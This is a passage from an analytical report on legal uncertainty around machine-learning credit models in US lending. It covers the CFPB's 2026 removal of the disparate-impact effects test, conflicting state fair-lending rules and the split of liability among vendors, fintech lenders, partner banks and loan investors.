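Vague standards had opposite effects in different firms. One engineer's firm searched large numbers of alternative models, and its legal department approved this because the developers used demographic data only to compare models they had already trained. A lawyer at a bank said the bank often did no statistical testing on models built from ordinary credit data, including some that used AI techniques, partly because the law was so unclear that the bank did not know what it would change.

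The bank went ahead with the models but cut back on the testing, so greater uncertainty can lead to less scrutiny instead of less machine learning. Other firms did search for alternatives but, according to one engineer, mainly wanted "a credible performance" that would satisfy an examiner. Much of the work was writing memos to justify a disparity the firm had already decided to keep.

The interviews have limits besides the absence of small lenders. Black and colleagues spoke to no state regulators, and they warn that interviewees may have left things out for legal reasons or tried to make their firms look good. Fair-lending staff might also exaggerate the value of clearer rules, because such rules would give them more influence in disagreements with the business side. Most importantly, the researchers wanted to learn how lenders test models and did not set out to explain why some lenders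 have none.

### A randomised experiment on managers

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an August 2019 test of whether reading about regulation makes managers less willing to adopt AI. The sample, recruited through an online survey company, was 1,245 US managers at firms with at least 50 employees, after inattentive respondents were removed. None worked in finance; about 43% worked in health care, 39% in retail and wholesale, and 19% in the automotive and transport industries.

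The researchers randomly divided the managers into five groups of about 250. Everyone read that early adopters of AI were starting to benefit from it. The control group then read that managers would need to think about bias, explainability, safety and privacy, with no mention of law. The other four groups each read about a different topic: a proposed federal law that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have; the approach of their own industry's regulator; existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights; or California's new privacy law. All the managers then estimated how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the following year, on a scale from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4.

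| Subject of the text | Difference from control group, in processes | 95% confidence interval | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | −0.62 | −1.10 to −0.14 | −18% |
| Proposed general AI law | −0.55 | −1.06 to −0.04 | −16% |
| California privacy law | −0.44 | −0.83 to −0.06 | −13% |
| The industry's own regulator | −0.39 | −0.87 to +0.10 | −11% |

These estimates adjust for differences between the managers and between their firms. Because the texts were assigned at random, the estimates are good evidence that reading them caused managers to state lower intentions. The same team later published the experiment in a journal as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), and reached the same overall conclusion that information about regulation reduces the intention to adopt.

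The result for existing law seems the most relevant to lenders, since that text covered only duties managers already had. Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to uncertainty about how those laws apply to AI. But managers might also plan to use less AI because the text reminded them that lawsuits are expensive, which would be a sensible reaction even if the law were clear.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change the uncertainty while keeping the average legal cost the same. It could tell one group of managers that a model has a 15% chance of leading to liability, and another that the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. If the second group was less willing to adopt the model, uncertainty would be the cause. The actual experiment made no such comparison, so it provides causal evidence about the effect of giving managers information on regulation, but the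 effect of uncertainty remains a conjecture.

The results give little evidence that specific rules deter firms less than general ones, although the researchers draw roughly that lesson from the weaker result for industry regulators. The estimates for the general law and for industry regulators differ by only 0.17 of a process, less than the standard error of either. The texts also differed in how strict the rules sounded. Managers in the automotive group, for instance, read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation, so any milder reaction from them could reflect leniency rather than clarity.

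Two further results fit the idea that firms hesitate when they think about the law. The managers who read about existing law planned to hire more managers and allotted about 2.7 percentage points more of their AI budget to developing a strategy, although the budget estimate was only marginally significant. Total AI budgets did not fall significantly. The reduction in planned adoption occurred mainly in firms with annual revenue below $10 million, for which fixed legal costs are the greatest burden. Small fintech lenders may be in a similar position.

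Applying the numbers to lending is still risky. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* notes that it measured managers' intentions, not what firms did. The typical respondent spent about seven minutes on the survey. Results also varied by industry. All four texts reduced planned adoption in retail by roughly a quarter, but none had a significant effect in the automotive group. A lender's managers might react less than the average respondent because examiners regularly remind them of the law, or more because refusing credit exposes a firm to legal claims that most uses of AI do not.

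### Legal doubt compared with other obstacles

Surveys of financial firms can show whether legal uncertainty matters more or less than practical problems. In the most useful one, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, asked firms what limited their use of AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results from 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks.

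| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |
| Safety, security and robustness of models | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| Consumer Duty and other conduct rules | 5% | 21% | 23% |

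The Consumer Duty bears more directly on lending decisions than any other item in the table, because this FCA rule requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. Only 5% of firms called it and related conduct rules a large constraint, one fifth of the share that cited staff shortages. Cost was not among the three leading non-regulatory constraints.

The survey also separated rules that firms found burdensome from rules that they found unclear. For the Consumer Duty, 23% of firms complained of a high burden and 13% of a lack of clarity. A third of firms found data protection rules burdensome. The most common complaint about clarity, made by 18% of firms, concerned intellectual property, which has little to do with underwriting. On these figures, UK firms complained about burden more often than about lack of clarity, so clearer guidance would address only the smaller part of their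 complaints.

The figures cover all uses of AI, from fraud detection to drafting documents, and firms rated 62% of those uses as low in importance. A lender could find the law clear enough to use a chatbot but too vague to use a credit model. Firms may also have hesitated to criticise the rules in a survey run by their regulators. Because British lenders operate under different law, the results are weak evidence of how US lenders would rank the same obstacles.

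Firms kept adopting AI despite these constraints. The share using it in the UK surveys rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Gradient boosting, the technique behind boosted-tree credit models, was the most common type of model in the 2024 survey, with 32% of reported uses. Uncertainty has therefore not stopped adoption altogether, but these figures cannot show how much faster firms would have moved under clearer rules.

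Other British evidence is mixed. CFOtech UK's *Outdated IT & regulation slow UK banks' drive for AI adoption* (2025) reported a survey of 150 banking leaders, who named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle alongside old computer systems and data problems. Only 55% of their banks had deployed AI. But firms mostly supported the existing approach at roundtables held in late 2025 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. They saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI* (2026).

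Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that the British finance ministry found strong support among firms for the current flexible rules in July 2026, but warned that adoption could stall or become uneven without greater clarity about how the rules apply. The delay may also arise inside the firms. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) attributes slow deployment to cautious risk departments and traditional methods of validating models, which led to calls for supervisors to update their expectations. The fair-lending departments in the American interviews were similarly cautious.

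### What borrowers may lose

If lenders keep a less accurate model, some people who would have repaid a loan do not get one. FinRegLab (2025) estimated the possible effect by building traditional and machine-learning models from the anonymised records of a national credit bureau and a large data aggregator. The best model, which combined machine learning with cash-flow data, had the highest approval rates overall and for most groups at most levels of risk. It also approved relatively few people who went on to default, so lenders did not have to accept greater losses to approve more applicants.

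The study's figures of about two million extra card accounts and 150,000 extra mortgages are upper estimates. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) explains that they apply the 4% gain to all the accounts that lenders opened in 2023 using similar cut-offs, about 55 million cards and 3.8 million mortgages. But some lenders already use machine learning, so part of the gain has already happened, and a person refused by one lender may borrow from another.

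Adding cash-flow data also improved accuracy and access, but by less than changing the modelling technique did. The guidance that GAO asked for in 2018 concerns alternative data, so on these averages its absence would affect the smaller of the two gains. But the averages may be misleading, because FinRegLab had too little information to measure the effect on people with short credit records, for whom cash-flow data matters most. The study also relied on accounts that lenders had opened, which provide the least information about people whom lenders usually refuse.

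Legal uncertainty would account for only part of this loss. If it explained a quarter of the shortfall, that would be about 500,000 card accounts and 38,000 mortgages. If it explained a twentieth, that would be about 100,000 and 7,500. The interviews and surveys show that many lenders regard unclear rules as a problem, and they describe plausible ways in which those rules raise costs. However, they do not compare lenders that faced clear rules with similar lenders that did not, so they cannot be used to determine which share is more accurate.

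Recent changes in US law will not easily provide that comparison, because the CFPB's July 2026 change to Regulation B both loosened the federal rule and created new uncertainty. If more lenders adopt machine learning afterwards, the looser rule could be the reason, and if fewer do, the new uncertainty could be. It would be a much better test if a regulator announced how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, without otherwise changing the law.

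## Conflicting federal and state rules on unintended discrimination

The federal regulation on credit discrimination stopped covering unintended discrimination on July 21, 2026. The law remains unsettled because the CFPB can rewrite its regulation but not ECOA, and courts decide what the statute means. The disparate-impact doctrine still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and to other loans under the laws of several states. A lender that uses one model nationwide therefore faces several rules at once, and some of them may change again while borrowers can still sue over today's decisions.

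### The effects test and its removal

The doctrine came to lending from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intentions. When Congress extended ECOA to race, age and other characteristics in 1976, a Senate committee cited *Griggs* in its report and said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

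The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B until the CFPB took over in 2011, relied on that report and a similar one from the House. In 1977 it added a statement that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. In official commentary issued in 1985, the Board summarised the three steps of a disparate-impact claim, from the disparity to the less discriminatory alternative. It gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft credit line, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. In another comment, the Board warned that claimants could use the effects test to challenge neutral factors in a credit-scoring system.

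In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to review their pending lending cases and the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. However, an executive order cannot amend a statute or prevent a borrower from suing.

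The CFPB proposed to remove the effects test in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026, without substantive changes. The agency had already stopped disparate-impact enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The OCC had also dropped disparate impact from its guidance to national banks. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which can enforce ECOA against nonbank lenders, decided to stop disparate-impact enforcement too.

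Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. A lender can still break the law by using neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if it designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis.

A boosted-tree model can combine its inputs into a close proxy for race without anyone having planned it, and the new text appears to permit that. But if the lender tests the model, discovers the proxy and keeps using it, a claimant could argue that the lender now intends the result.

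Several lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm that a statistical disparity cannot prove intentional discrimination on its own, and that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their models. The CFPB declined both requests. It left the question of proof to the courts and considered advice on testing too detailed for a regulation.

### What the statute means

The CFPB's argument rests mainly on wording. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the statute's purpose. The FHA, for example, makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" one, because of race. The federal law on age discrimination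 at work forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status because of age.

ECOA contains no such phrase. It forbids a lender "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The CFPB compares this wording with a different clause of the age-discrimination law, which simply bans discriminating because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), most of the justices agreed that this clause does not cover disparate impact.

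Opponents reply that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs, points out that *Griggs* used almost the same words to describe barriers an employer had not intended to be discriminatory. Congress wrote the 1976 version of ECOA with that decision in mind. The CFPB answers that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so Congress's choice between them reveals little.

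Section 805(a) of the FHA, which covers lending, is a harder problem for the CFPB. It forbids discrimination in home loans because of race and, much like ECOA, has no wording about effects, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB distinguishes the two laws by their surrounding text. Section 805 also protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, a protection they would hardly need if the law reached only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders consider a protected characteristic directly, for example by using age in a statistically sound scoring system.

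This explanation is plausible, but the CFPB concedes that the Supreme Court said little about why section 805(a) covers disparate impact. A judge could reasonably conclude that two similar bans on discrimination in lending should have the same meaning.

The two sides also disagree about ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far the lender's violation was intentional. Opponents infer that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the wording may refer only to degrees of intent, such as the difference between a deliberate violation and a reckless one.

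Later events in Congress are weaker evidence. Bills in 1995 and 1997 would have barred claims based on statistical disparities without proof of intent, and both failed. Opponents of the rule infer from this that Congress wanted to keep disparate impact. But bills fail for many reasons, and the CFPB cites a Supreme Court warning against treating Congress's inaction as approval.

#### What the courts have held

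Courts have generally allowed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but few have examined the statute's wording closely. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and only four federal appeals courts appear in the CFPB's review of the case law:

| Court | Case | Position on disparate impact under ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | *Miller v. American Express* (1982) | Accepted it |
| Fifth Circuit | *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) | Accepted it, but the Supreme Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds |
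| Sixth Circuit | *Midkiff v. Adams County Regional Water District* (2005) | Assumed it without deciding |
| District of Columbia Circuit | *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006) | Assumed it without deciding |

Appeals court support for disparate impact was much stronger under the FHA. All nine appeals courts that had considered the question before Congress amended the act in 1988 had ruled that it covered disparate impact. The Supreme Court took Congress's decision to leave the doctrine alone as a sign of approval. Opponents of the CFPB's rule make the same argument about ECOA, but so few appeals courts had ruled on the question that Congress had much less case law to approve.

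Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. The ruling also weakens the old effects test, which was itself an agency's interpretation. Some commenters on the proposal argued that the Federal Reserve's view deserves extra weight because the Board formed it shortly after Congress passed the law.

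On the text alone, the CFPB probably has the better argument. The history and the treatment of section 805(a) favour its opponents, so the result may depend on how much weight a court gives to anything beyond the text. The current Supreme Court gives the text great weight. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that the issue will reach that court and says its conservative majority may well rule that ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

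### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first suit in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test their models for discrimination. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, and that the CFPB failed to weigh the costs properly, skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and gave the public too little time to comment. They also dispute the authority of Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, to issue rules.

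BLDS and SolasAI say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on testing. They have a financial interest in the case and must show an injury to sue, so this is weak evidence about lenders in general. However, one would expect lenders to test less when examiners stop asking for the tests.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Under Judge Beryl Howell's timetable, the parties will file their last written arguments on January 12, 2027. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or a stay.

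The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It challenges the same three changes as the first: the removal of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and the new limits on special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that have trouble getting credit.

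A victory for the plaintiffs might still leave lenders uncertain. If a judge strikes down the rule because the CFPB followed the wrong procedure, the effects test returns to Regulation B, but the judge will not have decided whether ECOA supports the test. The CFPB could then issue the same rule again. A decision on the meaning of ECOA would be more useful, but a trial judge's reading does not bind other courts. Appeals from the two suits would go to different courts, which could disagree. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., has remarked, in *Garcia*, that ECOA lacks the wording about effects found in other statutes.

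Borrowers do not have to wait for either case, because anyone who sues a lender under ECOA can ask the judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation. A lender could face that argument in any federal district where it does business. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, written for lawyers who represent borrowers, suggests that the litigation could dampen the rule's effects while the industry waits for a decision. A lender that has put off a new model until the law is clear may have to wait years.

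### Mortgages and the Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows discrimination claims without proof of intent. The Supreme Court ruled this by five votes to four in *Inclusive Communities*, a case about a Texas agency that distributed federal tax credits for low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit argued that the agency approved too many projects in mostly Black parts of the inner city and too few in mostly white suburbs.

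The majority also set limits. The claimant must identify a particular policy and show that it caused the statistical disparity, because the disparity alone is not enough. A policy is unlawful only if it creates an artificial, arbitrary and unnecessary barrier. The nonprofit could not meet these requirements when the case returned to the trial court, and it lost in 2016.

How these limits apply to a machine-learning model is less clear. If the whole model counts as the policy, a claimant can compare its approval rates for different groups. If the claimant has to identify one input, the task is much harder, because each input's effect depends on many others. A lender would prefer the second approach, but it would have little basis for objecting that the claimant had not separated the inputs if it could not separate them itself.

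In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued its own rule on how to prove these claims. It replaced the rule with a version more favourable to defendants in 2020, restored the original approach in 2023, and proposed to repeal the rule on January 14, 2026. The repeal was still a proposal when NCLC described it, shortly before the change to Regulation B took effect. Repeal would remove HUD's guidance on what each side must prove, but claims could continue because they rest on the statute and the Supreme Court's decision.

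The FHA applies to any loan secured on a home, including a home equity line of credit, and to loans that pay for improving or maintaining a home. An unsecured $10,000 loan may fall within the act if it pays for a new roof, but not if it pays for a holiday. An online lender that asks applicants why they want the money may therefore have FHA loans in its personal-loan portfolio. For credit cards, car loans and most other personal loans, a disparate-impact claim has to rely on ECOA or state law.

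### State laws that go further

According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are particularly strong. State courts interpret these laws and do not have to follow the CFPB's view of ECOA.

New Jersey has the most explicit rule. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted regulations explaining how disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination applies to lending, housing and employment. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) singles out New Jersey in explaining that the CFPB's change leaves state law intact. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a national trade group, has challenged the New Jersey rule. If the challenge succeeds, lenders will lose a written standard but may still face claims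 under the state's statute.

Massachusetts has relied on enforcement. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models in underwriting. The models' inputs included the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. The company had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. It agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

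The Earnest case is useful to other lenders because it identifies a specific input and a specific failure. A college's default rate may well help predict repayment, so the settlement suggests that predictive value alone will not satisfy the attorney general. But the settlement does not bind courts or other lenders, and no judge decided whether the input was unlawful. The attorney general relied partly on the state's general ban on unfair practices, which is even less precise than a disparate-impact rule.

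Other states have also responded to the federal retreat. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law. On September 17, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). By then, California's legislature had passed a bill to step up the state's own enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

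Laws written specifically for AI add to the differences. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required companies using AI for important decisions, including loans, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a term that covered unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. The law was due to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers continued to reconsider it in 2026. A lender that relies on the 2024 text may therefore miss later amendments.

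Texas took the opposite approach. Its AI act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

Lenders' advisers disagree about whether the federal change has simplified matters. America's Credit Unions, a trade body, expects it to reduce uncertainty (*Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*). In *The Lady Doth Clarify Too Much*, written for banks, Compliance Alliance predicts a patchwork of rules in which banks relax their federal compliance too far and remain exposed under state law. The trade body is right about CFPB examinations, but the prediction of a patchwork is more convincing for a lender that operates in several states.

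### One model in three states

Suppose that a nonbank lender offers personal loans and mortgages in Texas, New Jersey and Massachusetts, and uses the same underwriting method for each product in all three. Its software approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. Nobody intended the gap. An alternative model predicts default almost as well and would approve 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90. As of early December 2026, these tests apply:

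| Loan | Federal law | State law |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, personal | ECOA: intent under Regulation B, disparate impact only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading | AI act: intent |
| Texas, mortgage | ECOA as above; FHA: disparate impact | AI act: intent; fair-housing law modelled on the FHA |
| New Jersey, personal | ECOA as above | Disparate impact under the state rule |
| New Jersey, mortgage | ECOA as above; FHA: disparate impact | Disparate impact under the state rule |
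| Massachusetts, personal | ECOA as above | Disparate impact, on the attorney general's view in the Earnest case |
| Massachusetts, mortgage | ECOA as above; FHA: disparate impact | Disparate impact, on the same view |

Disparate impact matters for five of the six kinds of loan, whatever happens to the CFPB's rule. The exception is the Texas personal loan, though the FHA may apply if the borrower spends the money on a house. Because Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, a private claimant there could also cite *Bhandari*, but a vacated judgment carries little authority.

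The lender could stop testing its Texas personal loans, but it would save little because it still has to test the same method for the other two states. If it used the existing model in Texas and the alternative elsewhere, it would have to validate and monitor two models, and its records would show that it knew of a less discriminatory model and used it only where state law required. Applying the strictest standard everywhere may well be cheaper.

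The CFPB accepts much of this reasoning. In its cost-benefit analysis, it predicts that lenders will save money on testing and feel freer to try new modelling techniques and data, but it adds that other federal and state laws limit these benefits and that some lenders may not change anything. It puts the one-time cost of adjusting to the new rule at no more than about $5,600 to $9,600 per firm. That estimate covers updating procedures and training staff, but not defending a lawsuit if the agency's interpretation turns out to be wrong. The CFPB agrees that smaller lenders may be affected more.

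#### Could fixing a disparity be unlawful?

The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it regards as intentional discrimination. On that view, a lender that switches to the alternative model to satisfy New Jersey could face a federal disparate-treatment claim under ECOA.

The closest precedent is an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer could take such a step only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

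Two differences from *Ricci* make a successful claim against the lender less likely. New Haven denied promotions to people who had already passed the exam, whereas a lender can choose between models before using either to decide applications. Both models would also judge every applicant by the same criteria, without using race. However, no court has settled how *Ricci* applies to the choice of a credit model. The CFPB's rule may also have weakened one defence, because a lender that makes personal loans can no longer easily say that it acted to avoid federal liability for disparate impact, and would have to point to state law instead.

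### Five years to sue

An applicant can sue a lender under ECOA up to five years after a violation. If a federal agency or the attorney general brings a case within that period, people harmed by the same conduct can sue up to one year after the case begins, even if the five years have run out. Private claimants under the FHA generally have only two years.

The period matters because courts normally apply their interpretation of a statute to past conduct as well. The CFPB's argument relies on the principle in *Loper Bright* that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. If the Supreme Court decided in 2029 that ECOA covers disparate impact, that principle would mean ECOA also covered it in 2026, when Regulation B stated the opposite. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but it is uncertain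 how far that defence would cover a particular model.

Suppose the lender in the example refuses 5,000 personal-loan applicants a month from August 2026, and such a ruling comes at the end of July 2029. By then it has refused 180,000 people, all still within the five years. Most have no claim, because they belong to no disadvantaged group or the alternative model would have refused them too. If 36,000 are Black and the alternative would have approved one in ten of them, 3,600 people could claim that they were refused a loan because of the lender's choice of model. If they lost an average of $500 each, for example by paying more interest to another lender, the damages come to $1.8 million.

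The lender might also have to pay the claimants' legal fees and punitive damages. In a class action, ECOA limits punitive damages to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, but it doesn't limit compensation for actual losses. If the lender kept the same model and no ruling came, the number of refusals still open to challenge would grow for five years, then level off at 300,000 as the oldest claims expired.

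A change of administration could have a similar effect without a court ruling. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, and a new CFPB director could propose to restore the effects test. A restored regulation would probably not govern earlier loans directly, but the agency would then tell courts that ECOA had always covered disparate impact. The applicant refused in August 2026 would still have more than two years left to sue when that term began.

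Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. The lender could therefore lawfully discard the August 2026 file in September 2028, almost three years before the applicant's time to sue runs out. It would have trouble showing why it chose the model or how the alternatives performed. Keeping the records for the full five years would preserve the evidence for the lender's defence, but also the evidence a claimant would need.

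## Who is liable when one firm builds the model and another lends

Several firms can be legally responsible for one credit decision. Suppose someone applies for a $10,000 unsecured loan on a fintech firm's website. A vendor supplies a score, the fintech firm feeds it into its own model and sets the interest rate, a partner bank issues the loan, and an investor buys it a few days later. If the applicant suffers discrimination, the firm that caused it may not be the one named on the loan.

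### Who counts as a creditor

ECOA's ban on discrimination applies to creditors. The statute's definition, which the lawyer Orender presents alongside the regulation's, covers anyone who regularly extends, renews, continues or arranges credit. It also covers an assignee (a firm that takes over the loan) that participates in the decision to lend. Regulation B defines a creditor as a person who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

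| Firm | Is it a creditor? |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Unclear: it depends on whether supplying a score counts as participating in the decision |
| Fintech firm | Yes, if it runs the model or sets the price |
| Partner bank | Yes, because it extends the credit |
| Investor | Only if it influences the decision to lend |

A fintech firm that only collected applications and passed them to lenders would have fewer duties. It would still have to obey the general ban on discrimination and the ban on discouraging applicants, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B.

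Under the commentary, a potential buyer of a loan may also count as a creditor if it influences the lending decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan. An investor that agrees in advance to buy every loan with an expected loss below 5% probably fits this description, since the fintech firm then has little reason to approve one with an expected loss of 6%. An investor that only chooses among loans already made probably does not. The difference matters most for refusals, because an investor can contribute to a refusal only by shaping the criteria beforehand, as there is no loan to buy.

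Even an investor that participates has some protection. Under Regulation B, a firm is not a creditor with regard to another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction. If the investor receives a report on March 1 showing that the model sets higher prices for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same risk, it can still claim the protection for loans it became involved with in February, but not for those it takes on in April.

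This rule gives an investor a reason not to ask for test results, although "reasonable notice" may include warning signs that the investor chose to ignore. After *Loper Bright*, a court could also decide that the statute does not allow this protection, which appears in the regulation but not in ECOA's definition of a creditor. The partner bank can hardly rely on the protection when the model rejects an applicant, because the bank itself is refusing the credit.

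### Why a bank answers for a model it cannot inspect

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on banks' dealings with outside firms, replacing each agency's earlier guidance (Federal Reserve, 2023). Under this guidance, a bank should plan the arrangement, investigate the other firm, negotiate a suitable contract, monitor performance and prepare for the relationship to end. For an underwriting model, that would include finding out how the fintech firm tests for discrimination and checking the results after lending begins.

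A partnership does not reduce the bank's direct responsibility, according to a client alert on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary. The guidance does not have the force of law, but the consultancy Patomak's *Federal Banking Regulators Release Final Guidance on Third-Party Risk Management* found it more prescriptive than what it replaced. *Third-Party Risk Management, Compliance Standards* (2023), from the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, warned that the number of steps and the range of relationships they cover could significantly reduce banks' reliance on outside firms, including fintech partners. The guidance also did not resolve the question about alternative data that banks had raised with GAO.

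If a bank could escape liability by hiring another firm to make its lending decisions, it would have a reason to choose partners that asked few questions about discrimination. Holding the bank responsible can seem unfair if the fintech firm treats its model as a trade secret, but the bank chooses whether to work with a firm that will not let it see the model.

Regulation B takes a similar approach to bought-in scoring systems that use an applicant's age. It allows such a system only if it is statistically sound. A lender may use a system that someone else built from several lenders' data, but the commentary makes the lender responsible for validating it on its own data once those data become available.

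When a vendor treats its model as a trade secret, a bank that receives only a score can still compare approval rates, estimate applicants' race and calculate an adverse impact ratio. It can also see how the ratio changes if it lowers the cutoff score from 650 to 620. But it cannot test the effect of dropping an input or giving it less weight, because that requires retraining the model. The bank can therefore find a disparity but cannot search for most of the less discriminatory alternatives. The vendor could run those searches to the bank's instructions, or an independent tester could run them under a confidentiality agreement.

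Applicants who sue have even less access. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, the claimants asked for the vendor's bias-testing data and for its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a judge refused both requests on May 29, 2026. The judge held that the test data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive that privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned its bias tests, the judge ruled.

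The judge also found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand, but some of those customers had told the claimants to get it from Workday. A refused borrower could face the same problem if the bank held the loan files and the vendor held the model. However, tests that a credit vendor runs to satisfy a partner bank would probably be harder to protect from disclosure, since they serve a business purpose as well as a legal one.

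### What contracts can and cannot shift

Banks and their vendors try to settle many of these problems by contract. A warranty is the vendor's promise that the model meets certain conditions, such as using no protected characteristic. Audit rights let the bank or its chosen expert examine the model and its records. An indemnity is the vendor's agreement to reimburse the bank for specified losses.

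None of these terms binds the applicant or a regulator. The applicant can still sue the bank, and the regulator can still order the bank to stop using the model. The bank also cannot recover more under an indemnity than the fintech firm is worth. If the bank owes $40 million and the fintech firm is worth $10 million, the bank will bear at least $30 million. If the contract limits the indemnity to one year's fees of $2 million, the bank's share is $38 million.

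Courts may also refuse to enforce an indemnity that shifts all liability. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court would not let a property developer recover the full cost of its violations of the FHA and disability law from its architect. The court reasoned that developers would have less reason to comply if they could pass on all of their liability. The case concerned the design of apartment buildings, and it remains unclear whether the same reasoning applies to ECOA.

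Audit rights may do more than indemnities to prevent discrimination, because the bank can use them before anyone is harmed. The disadvantage for the bank is that it may have to deal with any disparity an audit reveals.

### The tenant-screening cases

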